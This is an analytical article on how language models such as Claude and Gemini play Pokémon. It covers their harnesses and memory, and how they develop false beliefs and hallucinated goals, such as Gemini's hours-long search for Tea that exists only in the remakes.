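# Invented goals and lasting false beliefs in language models playing Pokémon

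## How language models play Pokémon and keep track of the game

Large language models are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, and most current ones can also take images as input. Since February 2025, developers have connected several of these models to Pokémon, a series of Nintendo role-playing games that began in 1996, and let them play for hundreds of hours, usually on the streaming site Twitch. David Hershey of the AI company Anthropic started the trend with Claude Plays Pokémon, a stream in which Anthropic's model Claude plays the game. Two freelance developers followed, Joel Zhang with Google's Gemini and Jonathan Verron with OpenAI's GPT, according to a January 2026 Wall Street Journal report republished by Mint.

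Hershey told Engadget, in *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, that he wanted somewhere to observe how Claude handles very long tasks. Long play also exposed an unusual kind of error, in which a model spends hours trying to fetch an item that the game does not contain or looking for a path that is not on the map. Understanding these errors requires a little knowledge of the game and more knowledge of the software that stores what has happened so far.

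### The game

Pokémon Red and Pokémon Blue are two versions of the same game, with the same map and story but slightly different sets of creatures. The player guides a young trainer around a map seen from above, catches Pokémon and uses them in turn-based battles. Numbered routes connect the towns, and some lead through caves. Eight towns have a gym, whose leader gives the player a badge when defeated. A player with all eight badges can challenge four expert trainers, called the Elite Four, and then the Champion. Defeating the Champion completes the game.

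The game controls the order in which a player can cross the map. A thirsty guard blocks one road until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. Small trees block other paths, and only a Pokémon that knows Cut can remove them. Cut is a field move, which works on the map outside battle. Other field moves let the player cross water, push boulders or fly to any town already visited. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a technical report with several pages on Zhang's stream, breaks the use of Cut into four steps: get the item that teaches it, find a Pokémon able to learn it, put that Pokémon on the team, and teach it. To do this in its first run, Gemini had to finish an errand on a ship, the S.S. Anne, and then catch a Bellsprout.

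Players can get past some obstacles only after talking to a particular character. According to *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, a viewer's post from early 2025, Claude's second run ended at 35,000 actions because the model never worked out that it had to talk to Bill, who lives outside Cerulean City. Whatever removes an obstacle is often far away from it. A player who is wrong about what a guard wants can search half the map for it, and nothing in the game will show that the search is hopeless.

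Mt. Moon is a cave with several levels on the way to Cerulean City, which has the game's second gym. Claude took 78 hours to get out of the cave in that second run. If all of the player's Pokémon faint, the player blacks out. The game then takes half the player's money and moves the player back to the last Pokémon Center visited, a building that heals the team. The player keeps all badges, items and Pokémon, but may have to travel a long way to return to the point of defeat.

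### One turn of play

A language model receives text and images and returns only text, so it needs software to show it the game, carry out its choices and store its memory. Developers call this software a harness. A turn is one cycle in which the model receives the state of the game, reasons and acts.

Zhang describes Gemini's turn cycle in his question-and-answer page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025; copy dated 12 June). His code, called the harness, runs Pokémon Blue in an emulator, a program that imitates the Game Boy console on an ordinary computer. At the start of each turn, the harness takes a screenshot and reads the player's position, the team's condition and details of the map from the game's memory. It lays a grid over the screenshot to help Gemini judge distances, then sends everything to the model. Each turn also includes standing instructions to try to beat Pokémon Blue, an explanation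 of how the harness turns the screen into text, and a few general tips. Gemini reasons about the situation in text, then either names a button or passes the problem to a specialised agent, a separate instance of the same model with narrower instructions. One such agent plans paths through mazes and another solves boulder puzzles. The harness extracts the button from the reply, presses it, waits for the game to catch up and starts the next turn.

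Claude's turns worked in much the same way. Hershey published a starter version of his code, and its documentation describes a loop that takes a screenshot, reads the game state from memory, and sends both to Claude. Hu quotes this documentation in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, a programmer's account of repeating a later run. On the 2025 stream, marks on the picture showed Claude where it could walk. Claude could also name a coordinate and have the harness handle the walking. Before each action, Claude wrote out its reasoning, often in several paragraphs, and the stream displayed that text.

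The harness gives the model data from the game's memory as well as a picture because these models read the Game Boy screen badly. Google reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro struggled to use the raw pixels, and that it played roughly as well when Zhang removed the images for one portion of the game. The harness therefore supplied the player's position and the team's health as correct text on every turn. The model still has to infer or recall other facts, such as what lies behind a closed door, what a guard wants, and whether the player has already finished an errand, and mistakes about these can persist.

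Turn counts from different harnesses are not directly comparable. Hu's *Further Optimizing the Vision-Only Harness* counts one screenshot plus one decision as a turn. Viewers of the Claude stream counted "actions", each of which could contain several inputs. Some researchers avoid the problem by counting single button presses, so a request for A, A and Down counts as three.

### Why the history does not fit

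On each turn, a model can consider only what fits in its context window, the limited amount of text and images it can receive at one time. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model on the early stream, had a window of 200,000 tokens.

By a rough estimate, the context window fills within hours. Suppose each action came with only 200 tokens of reasoning, about 150 words, which is less than the several paragraphs viewers describe. The 35,000 actions of Claude's second run would then produce 7 million tokens, thirty-five times what the window holds, not counting screenshots. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* estimates a pace of about 10,000 actions in 40 hours, which would fill the window in four hours. Other runs were much longer. Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) print excerpts in *Continual Harness* from Zhang's log of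 a 2025 run through Yellow Legacy, a fan-made reworking of the game, and these pass turn 172,000.

A larger context window delays the problem but doesn't remove it. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts more than a million tokens, but Zhang's harness used far fewer. According to his page, this was to save money, since developers pay for every token sent. Google gives a second reason, which is that once the context grew well past 100,000 tokens, Gemini tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. Google calls this observation anecdotal, and it comes from one model in one harness.

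The harness has to delete old turns, and the model has to write a summary to replace them. The summary records how the model interpreted the game, and once the harness has deleted the screenshots, the model can't check the summary against them.

### Gemini's summaries, goals and critic

Google's description of Gemini's memory applies only to the spring of 2025. Zhang changed the harness repeatedly during the first run, which began on 28 March and reached the end of the game on 2 May after 813 hours. He then used a fixed design for a second run, which started on 22 May and took 406.5 hours.

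In that design the context holds a running record of recent actions. Every 100 turns Gemini writes a summary, and the summary replaces the messages it covers. The summaries themselves pile up in the context, so every 1,000 turns the harness has them compressed again. Something that happened on turn 50 has thus gone through two rewritings by turn 1,000, each of them by a model that saw less of the original than the one before. (Zhang's own page is looser about the interval, giving "roughly every 100 actions" and warning that the number might change.)

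Gemini keeps a list of goals alongside the summaries. It has a primary, a secondary and a tertiary goal, plus others for contingency plans, preparation, exploration and team composition, and it can change them at any time. A task such as getting the move Cut can take many hours, and the list preserves the goal when the context is cleared along the way. It also preserves goals that have no basis. Google uses the phrase "context poisoning" to describe misinformation that has spread through both the goals and the summaries.

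The harness itself keeps the map. It uses the game's memory to record each tile the player has explored, with its type and the number of visits, and hides unexplored tiles. Gemini can misread or ignore the map, but it cannot add a nonexistent staircase to it. Until the summer of 2025, Gemini had no notes of its own. On 12 June, Zhang still listed letting the model write down important things as a possible improvement, with a question mark. By the Yellow Legacy run, in which Gemini beat the Elite Four that August, it had a notepad it could edit.

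Every 25 turns, another instance of Gemini, called Guidance Gemini (GG), acts as a critic. It is instructed to assess the player's conduct and point out errors, including hallucinations. According to *Gemini Plays Pokemon*, it bases its comments on the last 100 actions and adds a "Walkthrough" with advice on what to do next. The critic writes this walkthrough from what the model learned about Pokémon in training, not from a published guide, and Zhang warns that it can often be wrong or incomplete. The critic reads the same context as the player, so a false statement in the summaries reaches both.

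### Claude's summaries and note files

When Anthropic announced Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it briefly described the harness, which gave Claude basic memory, the pixels of the screen, and functions for pressing buttons and moving around. Together, these let Claude keep playing past its usual context limit. The basic memory consisted of summaries and a knowledge base. When the conversation grew too long, Claude wrote a summary, and the harness cleared the old messages and started a new conversation from that summary. The knowledge base held notes that Claude wrote in its own words, and clearing the messages did not erase them.

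Hershey replaced the memory system after the second run. In the version that viewers described in early 2025, Claude kept short-term and long-term notes in text files, and could create, edit or archive any number of files. In an example from the viewer's essay *the blackout strategy*, Claude might find a Pokémon Center and add its coordinates to the file on that town. Other files held its strategy, goals, progress and what it had explored of the current area. Claude loaded and unloaded files as needed. For example, it might unload its notes on Mt. Moon and load those on Cerulean City.

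This gave Claude much more control over its memory than Gemini had at the time. Gemini's summaries came on a schedule, and each one might drop a wrong detail, whereas a sentence in one of Claude's files stayed word for word until Claude changed it. Claude could also delete a file, including any correct notes in it, if it concluded that it no longer needed them. Even an accurate note had no effect on play while its file was unloaded.

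Claude also had a critic in those months. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* describes it as a second Claude that helped the player maintain its knowledge base. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, a comparison from April 2025, lists "Critic Claude" next to its Gemini counterpart and says that both had instructions meant to get the player out of common failures. *Research Notes* describes independent runs of Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's o3 on Pokémon Red that called a similar critic each time the harness summarised the context. All of these arrangements later changed. Hu recounts that the run Anthropic showcased in 2026 with its model Fable 5 used no maps, navigation aids or extra game data.

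### False beliefs, hallucinated objectives and being lost

Here, a false belief means a false statement about the game that a model writes down or repeats and then acts on. The term implies nothing about inner experience, and an observer can tell whether it applies from the model's text, the game and the button presses alone.

*the blackout strategy* mentions a small case in which Claude treated the bike shop in Cerulean City as an important hub joining different parts of the town. The shop exists and anyone can walk into it, but it doesn't connect any parts of the town.

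A hallucinated objective is a goal that depends on an item, instruction, place or event that isn't in the game the model is playing. The same essay reports that Claude at one point believed it needed an underground passage that does not exist, so it could not have achieved this goal however well it played. Every hallucinated objective includes the false belief that the missing thing exists, but many false beliefs, such as the one about the bike shop, don't lead the model to pursue something that isn't in the game.

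A model can be lost without having an invented goal or a false belief. In its third run, Claude spent 24 hours straight in Mt. Moon, walking in loops and taking the obvious route into a trap because it was shorter than the correct one. A player can know that a cave has an exit, want to reach it, and still fail for a day. The distinction is sometimes unclear, though. The viewer who described those 24 hours also saw Claude inching along solid walls, looking for openings that could not be there. A model that tests a wall this way is searching badly but is still only lost, until it records an opening in that wall and keeps coming back for it, at which point it has a false belief.

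The same viewer quotes a friend who thought the new note files improved Claude's navigation but didn't help at all when Claude wrongly decided it had already reached a goal.

### What the evidence consists of

Nearly all the evidence comes from people who built the streams or watched them, and the developers know the most. Karten and colleagues, including joint first author Zhang, print passages of Gemini's logged reasoning with turn numbers, so readers can see what the model wrote while it was going wrong. Developers have an interest in how their systems look, but both this paper and Google's report voluntarily describe embarrassing failures at some length.

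The livestreams let outsiders see the models' reasoning as it happened, and viewers' posts preserve much of it. These posts are vivid and often the only narrative of an episode, but they are a poor basis for measurement. Their writers did not necessarily see every stored file, wrote while a run was still under way, and had good reason to pick the funniest failures. Sources also number the runs differently. The run that one viewer calls Claude's third is the second in *the blackout strategy*, because the first attempt was little more than a test. Later replications such as Hu's come with public code and logs, so readers can check the quotations.

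None of these accounts gives the number of false beliefs in a run. Google says only that fixations on delusions are "not an uncommon occurrence" for people watching Gemini. The closest figure comes from Karten and colleagues, who counted 842 identical requests within 1,003 turns of the Yellow Legacy run, but this measures how long one failure lasted. The same paper reports "hallucination" scores, but they are for Gemma, Google's family of smaller open models, on short sets of test steps rather than whole games. To get a proper count, somebody would have to go through tens of thousands of turns, decide which statements about the game were false, and then decide which of those the model acted on.

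## Goals taken from other versions of the game

The best-known hallucinated objective came from remakes of the game being played. Gemini 2.5 Pro was playing Pokémon Blue. In Red and Blue, a thirsty guard accepts any drink from the vending machine. In FireRed and LeafGreen, the 2004 remakes, he wants a special item called Tea, which Red and Blue do not contain. Google reports that Gemini decided at several points that it needed the Tea to progress, and that it spent "many, many hours" looking for it or trying to give it to the guard.

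### Why the search could not end

Gemini's memory of the guard is correct for FireRed. The remakes keep the towns, the characters and most of the story, so nearly everything Gemini could observe at the guard's post fitted both games. In both, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player gives him the right drink, but which drink he wants differs between them.

Gemini's standing instructions named the game, Blue, on every turn. But a model also has to connect each fact it recalls with the right version, which is harder. Guides to the original and the remake use the same names for the same places, which probably makes their contents easy to mix up, though Google did not test this explanation. Weaker models make cruder mistakes of the same kind. In Hu's *The Brave Wanderer* (2026), a small Qwen model playing FireRed listed the three Pokémon a player can start with as Chikorita, Totodile and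 Treecko. FireRed offers none of these three, which all come from later generations of the series.

A player can discover the mistake about the starters within minutes, because the real three are on a table. The Tea was much harder to rule out. Gemini couldn't end its search by finding the Tea, which didn't exist in its version of the game, and nothing it came across counted clearly against the item. After finding nothing in a room, Gemini could still suppose that the Tea was in another room, or that someone in the same room would hand it over later, since characters in Pokémon often give items only after an event elsewhere. The guard's refusal to move also fitted the false belief, because in FireRed he refuses a player who has no Tea.

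So Gemini had to either doubt the recalled fact or try an ordinary drink for some other reason. It must have handed over a drink eventually, since it finished the game, but Google doesn't say what led it to.

The critic was a poor safeguard against this sort of error because its walkthroughs came from the same training and could mix up the same two games. Google traces some of Gemini's fixations to the critic's advice. Others came from the list of goals. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025), a commentary on Google's report, describes that list as a bigger problem than the faulty recall.

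### The instruction to play as a newcomer

For the second run, Gemini was prompted to act as a player completely new to the game and to disregard what it had learned in training about game events, item locations and where wild Pokémon appear. Google says the change was meant to reduce hallucinations and to give a cleaner test of whether Gemini could reason its way through the game.

Google says the prompt appears to have worked at least partially, because Gemini avoided several hallucinations from other games in the second run. Elsewhere in the same report, it says only that the prompt "plausibly" reduced them. Google doesn't report how many hallucinations occurred in either run or describe a comparison run without the prompt. It also suspects that the prompt hurt Gemini's play in a few critical places by keeping it from using correct knowledge of the game, but doesn't name the places.

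Some loss of this kind is hard to avoid. Gemini needs the instruction because it can't reliably tell that the Tea belongs to FireRed, so the instruction has to cover everything the model remembers, including the fact that the guard in Blue will accept a lemonade.

It is also unclear how far a model can follow such an instruction. Hu gave Claude Fable 5 a similar one for a run through FireRed in July 2026, telling it not to rely on memorised knowledge of Pokémon games and to believe the screen whenever the two conflicted. Fable 5 still kept recalling the game. On turn 1,725, it identified an ordinary opponent in its reasoning as the boy from Route 3 who opens with a line about shorts, and tried to remember which Pokémon he uses.

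Hu argues that no prompt can switch this off, because a model needs knowledge from training even to recognise a dialogue box. The prompt may still have affected what Fable 5 did with its memories. On turn 78 it wrote down which Pokémon its rival would choose, then waited for the screen to confirm the choice before moving on. (This is Hu's reading of one run, and there was no run without the instruction to compare it with.)

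Checking memory against the screen works well when the next screen will show whether a prediction was right. It would have helped less with the Tea, because no single screen in Blue shows that the item does not exist. Gemini would have had to treat several refusals and a long, unsuccessful search as evidence against its memory of the item.

### Did the Tea cost Gemini 400 hours?

PC Gamer's *Google AI happens to be really bad at playing Pokémon* attributes the 813 hours of Gemini's first run to two causes, the Tea and what Google calls "agent panic". In agent panic, Gemini repeatedly wrote that it had to heal or escape when its Pokémon were weak, and its reasoning got visibly worse. GamesRadar+ makes the weaker claim that both were among the reasons the run took so long.

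The second run, with the newcomer prompt, took 406.5 hours, exactly half as long. The prompt may not explain all of the difference, because much else changed between the runs. For the Tea alone to explain it, Gemini would have had to spend about 17 days of continuous play on the Tea in the first run. Google doesn't give the total time spent on the Tea, so its actual share can't be calculated from the published figures.

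The two runs differed in both model and harness. The first used a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled Exp 03-25, and the second used Preview 05-06. In the first run, Zhang added the agent for boulder puzzles only after Gemini had solved two of the four in Victory Road, the cave before the Elite Four, and was making slow progress on the rest. In the second run, Gemini had that agent from the start.

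Zhang also intervened during the first run. According to The Decoder, he limited the use of escape items and corrected glitches. On his own page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon*, he admits to giving one specific hint, that Gemini had to talk to a certain enemy twice to get a key. For the second run, he ruled out interventions unless a limitation of the system left Gemini completely stuck. Such help would have shortened the first run, so not all the differences between the runs favour the second.

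The routes also differed. In the second run, Gemini went through the Seafoam Islands, which it had bypassed in the first. Google considers this optional five-floor cave of boulder puzzles probably the hardest dungeon in the game. Even with this extra work, the second run took half as many hours as the first.

The Safari Zone allows a more direct comparison of the two runs. The player pays to enter, gets 500 steps per visit, and has to find two field moves within those steps. Gemini needed 17 attempts in the first run and 5 in the second. The newer model, the finished harness, and luck are the more likely explanations for this improvement. The Tea is unrelated to it, and an instruction to disregard item locations should, if anything, have made the Safari Zone harder.

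The search for the Tea wasted time, and a lot of it according to Google. Measuring how much time the newcomer prompt saved would require running the same model in the same harness with and without the prompt, preferably several times each.

### Oak's Parcel

Recalling what comes next in a game helps a model a lot when it recalls the right game. On turn 78 of Hu's FireRed run, for example, Fable 5 had just picked Bulbasaur as its first Pokémon. It wrote in its notes that its rival would take Charmander and start a battle. After that, it planned to walk north to Viridian City, collect "Oak's Parcel" at the shop, and bring it back to Professor Oak in exchange for a Pokédex, the game's catalogue of Pokémon.

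The game had shown it none of this. The rival took Charmander on the next turn, and the shop clerk handed over the parcel on turn 219, 141 turns after the note. Hu was using a Chinese fan translation, so the English name "Oak's Parcel" could never have come from the screen. Fable 5's notes and reasoning also mention "Viridian" 304 times, although the game prints the city's name in Chinese characters.

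With both Oak's Parcel and the Tea, the model named an item it had not seen in the run and set out to get it. Only the Tea counts as a hallucinated objective, and only because it doesn't exist in Blue, while the parcel does exist in FireRed. An observer who had never played either game could not have told the good plan from the bad one by reading the model's text. A rule against any goal not yet suggested on screen would therefore also have stopped Fable 5 from planning a correct route through the opening of FireRed.

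A model can partly protect itself from such mistakes by leaving uncertain details open. Hu's *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* describes a run from August 2026 in which Fable 5 called the game Pokémon Ruby throughout its notes. The game was Sapphire, a paired version with a different gang of villains. Fable 5 never checked, but when it predicted a fight with the villains it wrote "Team Aqua/Magma", which covered both games. Hu reports no time lost to the mistake. If Gemini had similarly written that the thirsty guard wanted "Tea or some other drink", it would have had a reason to try the vending machine.

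### A game with no walkthrough to remember

Pokémon Crystal gave Hu an early hint of what a model does when it can't play from memory. Fable 5 seemed to know the game only in outline. It knew which city came next and whose errand to run, and it correctly worked out that the ledges on Route 29 can be crossed in only one direction. But it never got across the route in 763 turns over three attempts, each from the beginning of the game.

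*The Brave Wanderer* reports a longer test. Hu had Fable 5 play Pokémon Team Rocket Edition, a fan-made game in which the player joins the criminal gang that is the enemy in FireRed. Hu considers the game essentially absent from the model's training data. The run lasted 2,000 turns, the same as the FireRed run, and Hu compared the two logs.

| | FireRed | Fan-made game |
|---|---|---|
| Progress after 2,000 turns | First badge, partway along Route 3 | Middle of the first mission |
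| Time a person would need to get there | About 2.5–3 hours | About 40–60 minutes |
| "Blocked" in the model's own text | 264 | 905 |
| Records of repeated dialogue | 6 | 34 |
| Text produced, in tokens | 513,000 | 921,000 |
| Repeated screen images | 8% | 11% |
| Updates to the notes | 68 | 66 |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |

Fable 5 got about a third as far while producing 80 percent more text. It mostly struggled to find its way. On turn 456 it faced a building with a Poké Ball emblem, recognised that it looked like a Pokémon Center, and walked on. On turn 1,570 it accepted an errand and noted that the person it needed was at the Pokémon Center on that island, but then went back to its base. By turn 1,968 it was still guessing whether an unexplored staircase might lead to the town or the Center.

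Fable 5 was badly lost, but it was looking for a building that exists. Hu, who read all 2,000 turns, writes that the model's judgement about the story "never missed once". If that is right, Fable 5 misunderstood no errand and pursued no invented item. That would make sense if hallucinated objectives mostly come from remembering the wrong walkthrough, since a model that remembers no walkthrough can't take a wrong item from one.

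The comparison is too weak to establish this. Hu made only one run of each game, and runs with identical settings can differ a great deal. The games also differ in difficulty. Hu concedes that the maze at the start of the fan-made game is much harder than the opening of FireRed, so a model with no memory of either game might also have done worse there. The part that Fable 5 reached would take a person less than an hour to play, which leaves few chances to misunderstand the story, and Hu alone judged whether it had.

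The harness may also have differed. Hu says it was the same for both games, but for the Sapphire run, which came between them, Hu had rewritten the note-taking instructions and removed the advice to use short button sequences. *The Brave Wanderer* does not specify which version of these instructions the later run used.

The counts are also rough. The figure for "blocked" counts uses of the word in the model's text, and Hu's harness could not record actual collisions with walls. The raw count more than triples in the fan-made game, but Fable 5 also wrote much more there, and the rate per thousand tokens roughly doubles, from about 0.5 to about 1.0. Even these rates are approximate, because the token totals include reasoning that the logs show only in summarised form. The figure for repeated dialogue includes a few deliberate repeats.

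The fan-made game was also partly familiar. Its opening takes place in a warehouse borrowed from FireRed, and Fable 5 correctly recalled that the original warehouse had doors with passwords and used them as an analogy in its reasoning.

The Tea raises a different problem from the one this experiment tested. Fable 5 knew almost nothing about the fan-made game, whereas Gemini had detailed knowledge that was wrong for the game it was playing. Hu has announced a closer test as the next experiment in the series. It would use FireRed with its familiar graphics but a secretly rearranged map, so a model that followed the remembered route would go the wrong way. Hu does not appear to have published a result by early October 2026. That test would still concern places more than items. To reproduce Gemini's mistake directly, an experimenter could leave the map alone, change the item the guard wants,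 and measure how long the model keeps looking for the old one.

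## Misread screens, places and dialogue

Gemini's false belief about the Tea came from its training, but many other false beliefs start during the run, with a screen the model has just seen. The model may report an object that isn't there, such as a staircase where the game shows a bed, or it may describe the screen correctly but draw the wrong conclusion. It can also misunderstand or misremember what a character told it to do. Misread pictures are the best documented of these errors because anyone watching a stream can compare the model's text with the screen beside it.

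### Three models in the same rooms

*Research Notes*, an anonymous programmer's account that Julian Bradshaw edited and posted, is the closest thing to a side-by-side comparison from 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 played with nearly the same harness, which printed coordinates on each screenshot and coloured impassable squares red, open ground cyan and characters maroon.

Even with this help, the models misread the first room of the game. The player starts in a bedroom with a staircase in the back right corner. All three models usually headed for the bed in the lower left or the plant in the lower right, and stated confidently that the stairs were there. They then wandered for 50 to 70 actions, sometimes more, until they found the real staircase by chance. Only o3 ever identified the staircase and walked straight to it, on one of several tries. The programmer also once saw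 o3 spend hundreds of actions in that room mistaking the bed for the staircase.

Claude and Gemini would mistake open ground for a building and walk up and down looking for its door. Gemini interpreted the screen somewhat better overall. It recognised Pokémon Centers much more reliably and more often noticed the red mat that marks a building's exit. When the programmer asked Claude to map its surroundings in Viridian Forest using text characters, it drew an almost solid forest with no landmarks.

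Claude also couldn't tell a tree that Cut removes from an ordinary tree. The programmer suspected that this alone might explain why Gemini had got further on its own stream. A reader pointed out underneath that Zhang's harness finds those trees in the game's memory and labels them for Gemini, so Gemini's progress past them says little about its eyesight. (The same reader still thought Gemini saw better, because it sometimes picked out the right tree from a screenshot and Claude never did.)

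The worst errors came from o3. In Professor Oak's laboratory, it thought the three Poké Balls containing the starting Pokémon were two tiles left of their actual position. The error lasted for hundreds of actions, during which o3 talked to Oak and the rival and picked up Charmander by mistake. Elsewhere, it misidentified something as a Pokémon Center for 800 actions.

All three models often mistook Oak's aide, who wears glasses and stands at the front of the laboratory, for Oak. They would then take hundreds of actions trying to get the game started with him, despite having talked to him more than once. All three correctly recalled that the player first has to meet Oak in the grass north of town, and trusting that memory would have ended the search. Gemini's mistake over the Tea, by contrast, came from trusting its memory of the game.

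When the harness did not state the player's location, the models freely made one up and acted on it. The programmer saw one speculate that it had teleported four cities away. Even when the harness stated the correct location, the models quite often argued that it was clearly wrong. Claude did the same on the public stream, where it insisted that the gym in Cerulean City was a burgled house in the same city and that the game's memory must be mistaken. Only stern instructions to trust the stated location absolutely suppressed this.

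These are informal observations. The programmer doesn't say how many attempts each model had, and kept changing the instructions. The programmer also had to format the game data differently for each model, because o3 did not reliably read it in the form that suited Claude. A ranking of the three models on this evidence would be unreliable. Formatting is less likely to explain why all three walked to the wrong piece of furniture.

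### The elevator and the tables

Claude Opus 4.5, which played on Anthropic's stream in late 2025, was much better at identifying what was on screen. It recognised gyms, shops and Pokémon Centers as soon as they appeared and no longer had trouble finding doors. But in the Team Rocket Hideout it still made one of the mistakes that viewers remember best.

The hideout is the underground base of a criminal gang, and the player has to find an elevator there to reach the gang's leader. Viewers reported that after hours of looking, Claude mistook a pair of tables for brown elevator doors and wrote, "I FOUND THE ELEVATOR!" They did not report how long it kept treating the tables as an elevator. On another occasion, Claude mistook a grey wall for the elevator, although the elevator really was in that direction and Claude had correctly spotted it earlier.

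In Claude's defence, the elevator in Pokémon Red barely looks like an elevator. One reader compared it to a strange rug. A player expecting a pair of doors could mistake the tables for the elevator.

Claude also failed to notice arrow tiles that it needed in the hideout. These tiles slide the player in the direction they point. At one spot, the only way forward was to take two arrows pointing left, while Claude knew the elevator was to the right. It stood there dozens of times but seemed to notice the arrows fewer than five times, and it was stuck for about 9,000 turns. It also kept stepping onto green boxes as if they were arrow tiles, but only when it was close to the goal. Elsewhere it mostly seemed able to tell the two apart.

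### Four days around Erika's gym

Opus 4.5 was stuck for days outside Erika's gym, the fourth in the game, before it entered the hideout. A small tree blocks the way to the building, and Opus 4.5 had a Pokémon that could remove it with the move Cut. Instead, it spent about 8,000 turns walking in circles around the top of the gym, trying to get through solid walls. It knew that Cut had something to do with getting in, so it tried to use the move on the roof.

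Viewers put the time at about four days. The run averaged roughly 160 turns an hour or a little less overall, and at that pace 8,000 turns take a bit over two days, so the four days may include interruptions or slower stretches. The published description covers what Claude did at the gym but does not quote what it wrote there, so it is unclear whether Claude mentioned the tree and dismissed it or never mentioned it.

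Claude eventually gave up and went to the hideout instead, which the game allows. When it came back more than 13,000 turns later, it found the tree almost immediately. In a sequence captured by a viewer, it walked past the tree while looking for an open path, then spotted it minutes later on the way back, when it was no longer looking for one. There are more of these trees inside the gym, around Erika herself, and Claude spent another few hours on those.

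Claude overlooked the tree at the gym's only entrance and then had to explain why the gym seemed closed. Both of its explanations, that there was a gap in the wall and that the roof could be cut, were false. Poor image recognition can't fully explain the oversight, because the same model saw the same tree once it was looking for something else.

### Can a goal change what a model sees?

The viewer who described these episodes thought Opus 4.5 was much more prone to misidentify an object as the thing it was looking for, and that it relied less on the picture the closer it got to its goal. The viewer suggested that the model's attention mechanism, which weighs some parts of the input more heavily than others, screens out whatever seems irrelevant to the task. This is a guess from watching the stream, and nobody looked inside the model to check it.

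The same result can also arise more simply. A model describes a screen using both the picture and all the other text in its context. If the picture is hard to read and the context has mentioned an elevator for hours, "elevator" becomes a likely word for any brown object on the screen. The model may leave out an object unrelated to the search because no earlier text makes a mention of it more likely.

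A comment under *Research Notes* gives this idea some indirect support. The commenter was testing models on FireRed, mostly Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and weaker relative of 2.5 Pro. When the commenter told the model that a feature such as the red exit mat existed, but not where it was, the model would often start to see the mat properly and use it. Since the added text improved how the model read the screen, a false expectation could plausibly lead a model to see an elevator that isn't there.

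*Claude Plays Pokemon*, a blog analysis of the first version of the stream, includes a stored note from Claude 3.7 that fits the same pattern. Claude recorded that it was in Cerulean City at coordinates (21, 26), directly in front of the entrance to the Pokémon Center, but it was in front of an ordinary house. It planned first to enter the Center and heal its Pikachu, which had 10 of 36 health points left, and its Nidorino, which had 10 of 51. According to the note, it had earlier mistaken the city's bike shop for the Pokémon Center.

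Such an error can also look convincing in writing. The note's coordinates for Claude's own position were presumably right, since they would have come from the game's memory. But Claude attached a false label to them and added a blue roof and a range of tiles that the building supposedly covered. It discovered the mistake a few steps later, when it tried to go in and nothing happened.

Misreadings could be spread evenly over all objects and still seem more common around the goal in viewers' accounts. Viewers notice a misreading when it affects play, and it affects play mostly when it concerns the goal. If Claude had mistaken a pair of tables for a bed on its way somewhere else, it would have walked on and nobody would have recorded the mistake. The green boxes are better evidence than the tables because the viewer compared how Claude handled the same objects near the goal and away from it.

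It would be easy to properly test whether the goal affects how the model reads the screen. An experimenter could show the model each saved screenshot several times, with different goals written above it, and count how often its descriptions mention an elevator. None of the accounts of these runs includes such a test.

### Right about the screen, wrong about the game

The simplest example of a wrong inference comes from the commenter who used Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model correctly gave its own position as (8,2) and that of the character it was trying to talk to as (8,3), below it. It then chose to move up to (8,1) to talk to him.

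Most cases are less crude. Opus 4.5 could see that battles with other trainers kept starting, but it never worked out that walking in front of a trainer starts them, and it treated the battles as something like chance encounters. Claude 3.7 marked the burgled house in Cerulean City as explored after seeing only its front half. The way out of the city is through the back of the house, and Claude didn't find it for days.

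Knowledge from training can also contribute to a mistake. In the coloured version of Pokémon Red on Claude's stream, Cerulean City has blue roofs. Opus 4.7 mistook a building with "Poké" on its sign for the shop because its roof was blue. In later Pokémon games, shops have blue roofs and Pokémon Centers have red ones. Claude read the sign and the colour correctly but applied a rule from other games.

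It can be hard for an observer to tell whether a model failed to see something on the screen or saw it and misjudged what it was. Claude Opus 4.6 was stuck for months in Victory Road, where the player has to push boulders onto switches in the floor. One account says it couldn't see the switches. Another regular viewer says it did notice that the switch tile looked different, and sometimes even wrote that it might be a switch, but then took it for an item or dismissed it as "floor decoration". The distinction matters because sharper images would help a model that can't see the switches but do little for one that sees them and misidentifies them.

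### Moving a guard by visiting a house

Google quotes an odder inference from Gemini 2.5 Pro. When a guard was blocking an entrance, Gemini proposed to walk into a house and come out again, after which "hopefully the guard who is blocking the entrance might move". Google gives this as an example of a delusion that is "obviously nonsensical to a human". It doesn't say which guard this was, which run it happened in, or how long Gemini persisted. Gemini seems to have correctly identified the guard and the entrance he was blocking, but it was wrong about what would make him leave.

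But people who know the game may find Gemini's guess less silly than Google does. Pokémon Red and Blue have many hidden triggers. The player does something in one place, the game changes a value in its memory, and a character somewhere else moves, often without any message. In Cerulean City, a police officer stands in front of the burgled house until the player has visited Bill, helped him and received a ticket for the S.S. Anne. Gemini's guess had the right general form, since the officer does move after a visit to a house, but it left out what the player has to do inside, which is essential. Claude's second run failed at this trigger.

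Human players make similar guesses when they can't see the rule. Several readers of *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* recalled examples from their own experience. One, at eight or nine, couldn't leave the first floor of the game's opening house because the player has to stand on a carpet and press Down to exit. Another, who played as a child without knowing English, tried a healing potion on a Pokémon at full health and correctly saw that nothing changed. Not knowing that potions only restore lost health, the child concluded that they were useless or that items only made text appear.

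Some of the game's real solutions also look like mistakes. Van der Velde's *An AI's mission to 'teach' itself Pokemon Red is going as well* (March 2025) described Claude trapped in a back garden in Cerulean City. The way out was through the rear of a house, but nothing on the screen marked it, so the correct move was to walk into what looked like a solid wall. This example makes Claude's attempts to get through the walls of Erika's gym seem a little more reasonable, but it doesn't explain why they continued for 8,000 turns.

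An odd idea also helped Gemini once. On the Cycling Road, a slope that forces the player south, it got stuck on a tile it could have walked off only by pressing buttons faster than the harness allowed. Walking, an Escape Rope and the move Dig all failed. After four hours it thought of the field move Fly, which worked. Google points out that the situation can't arise in the normal game, so Gemini could not have remembered the answer from a guide.

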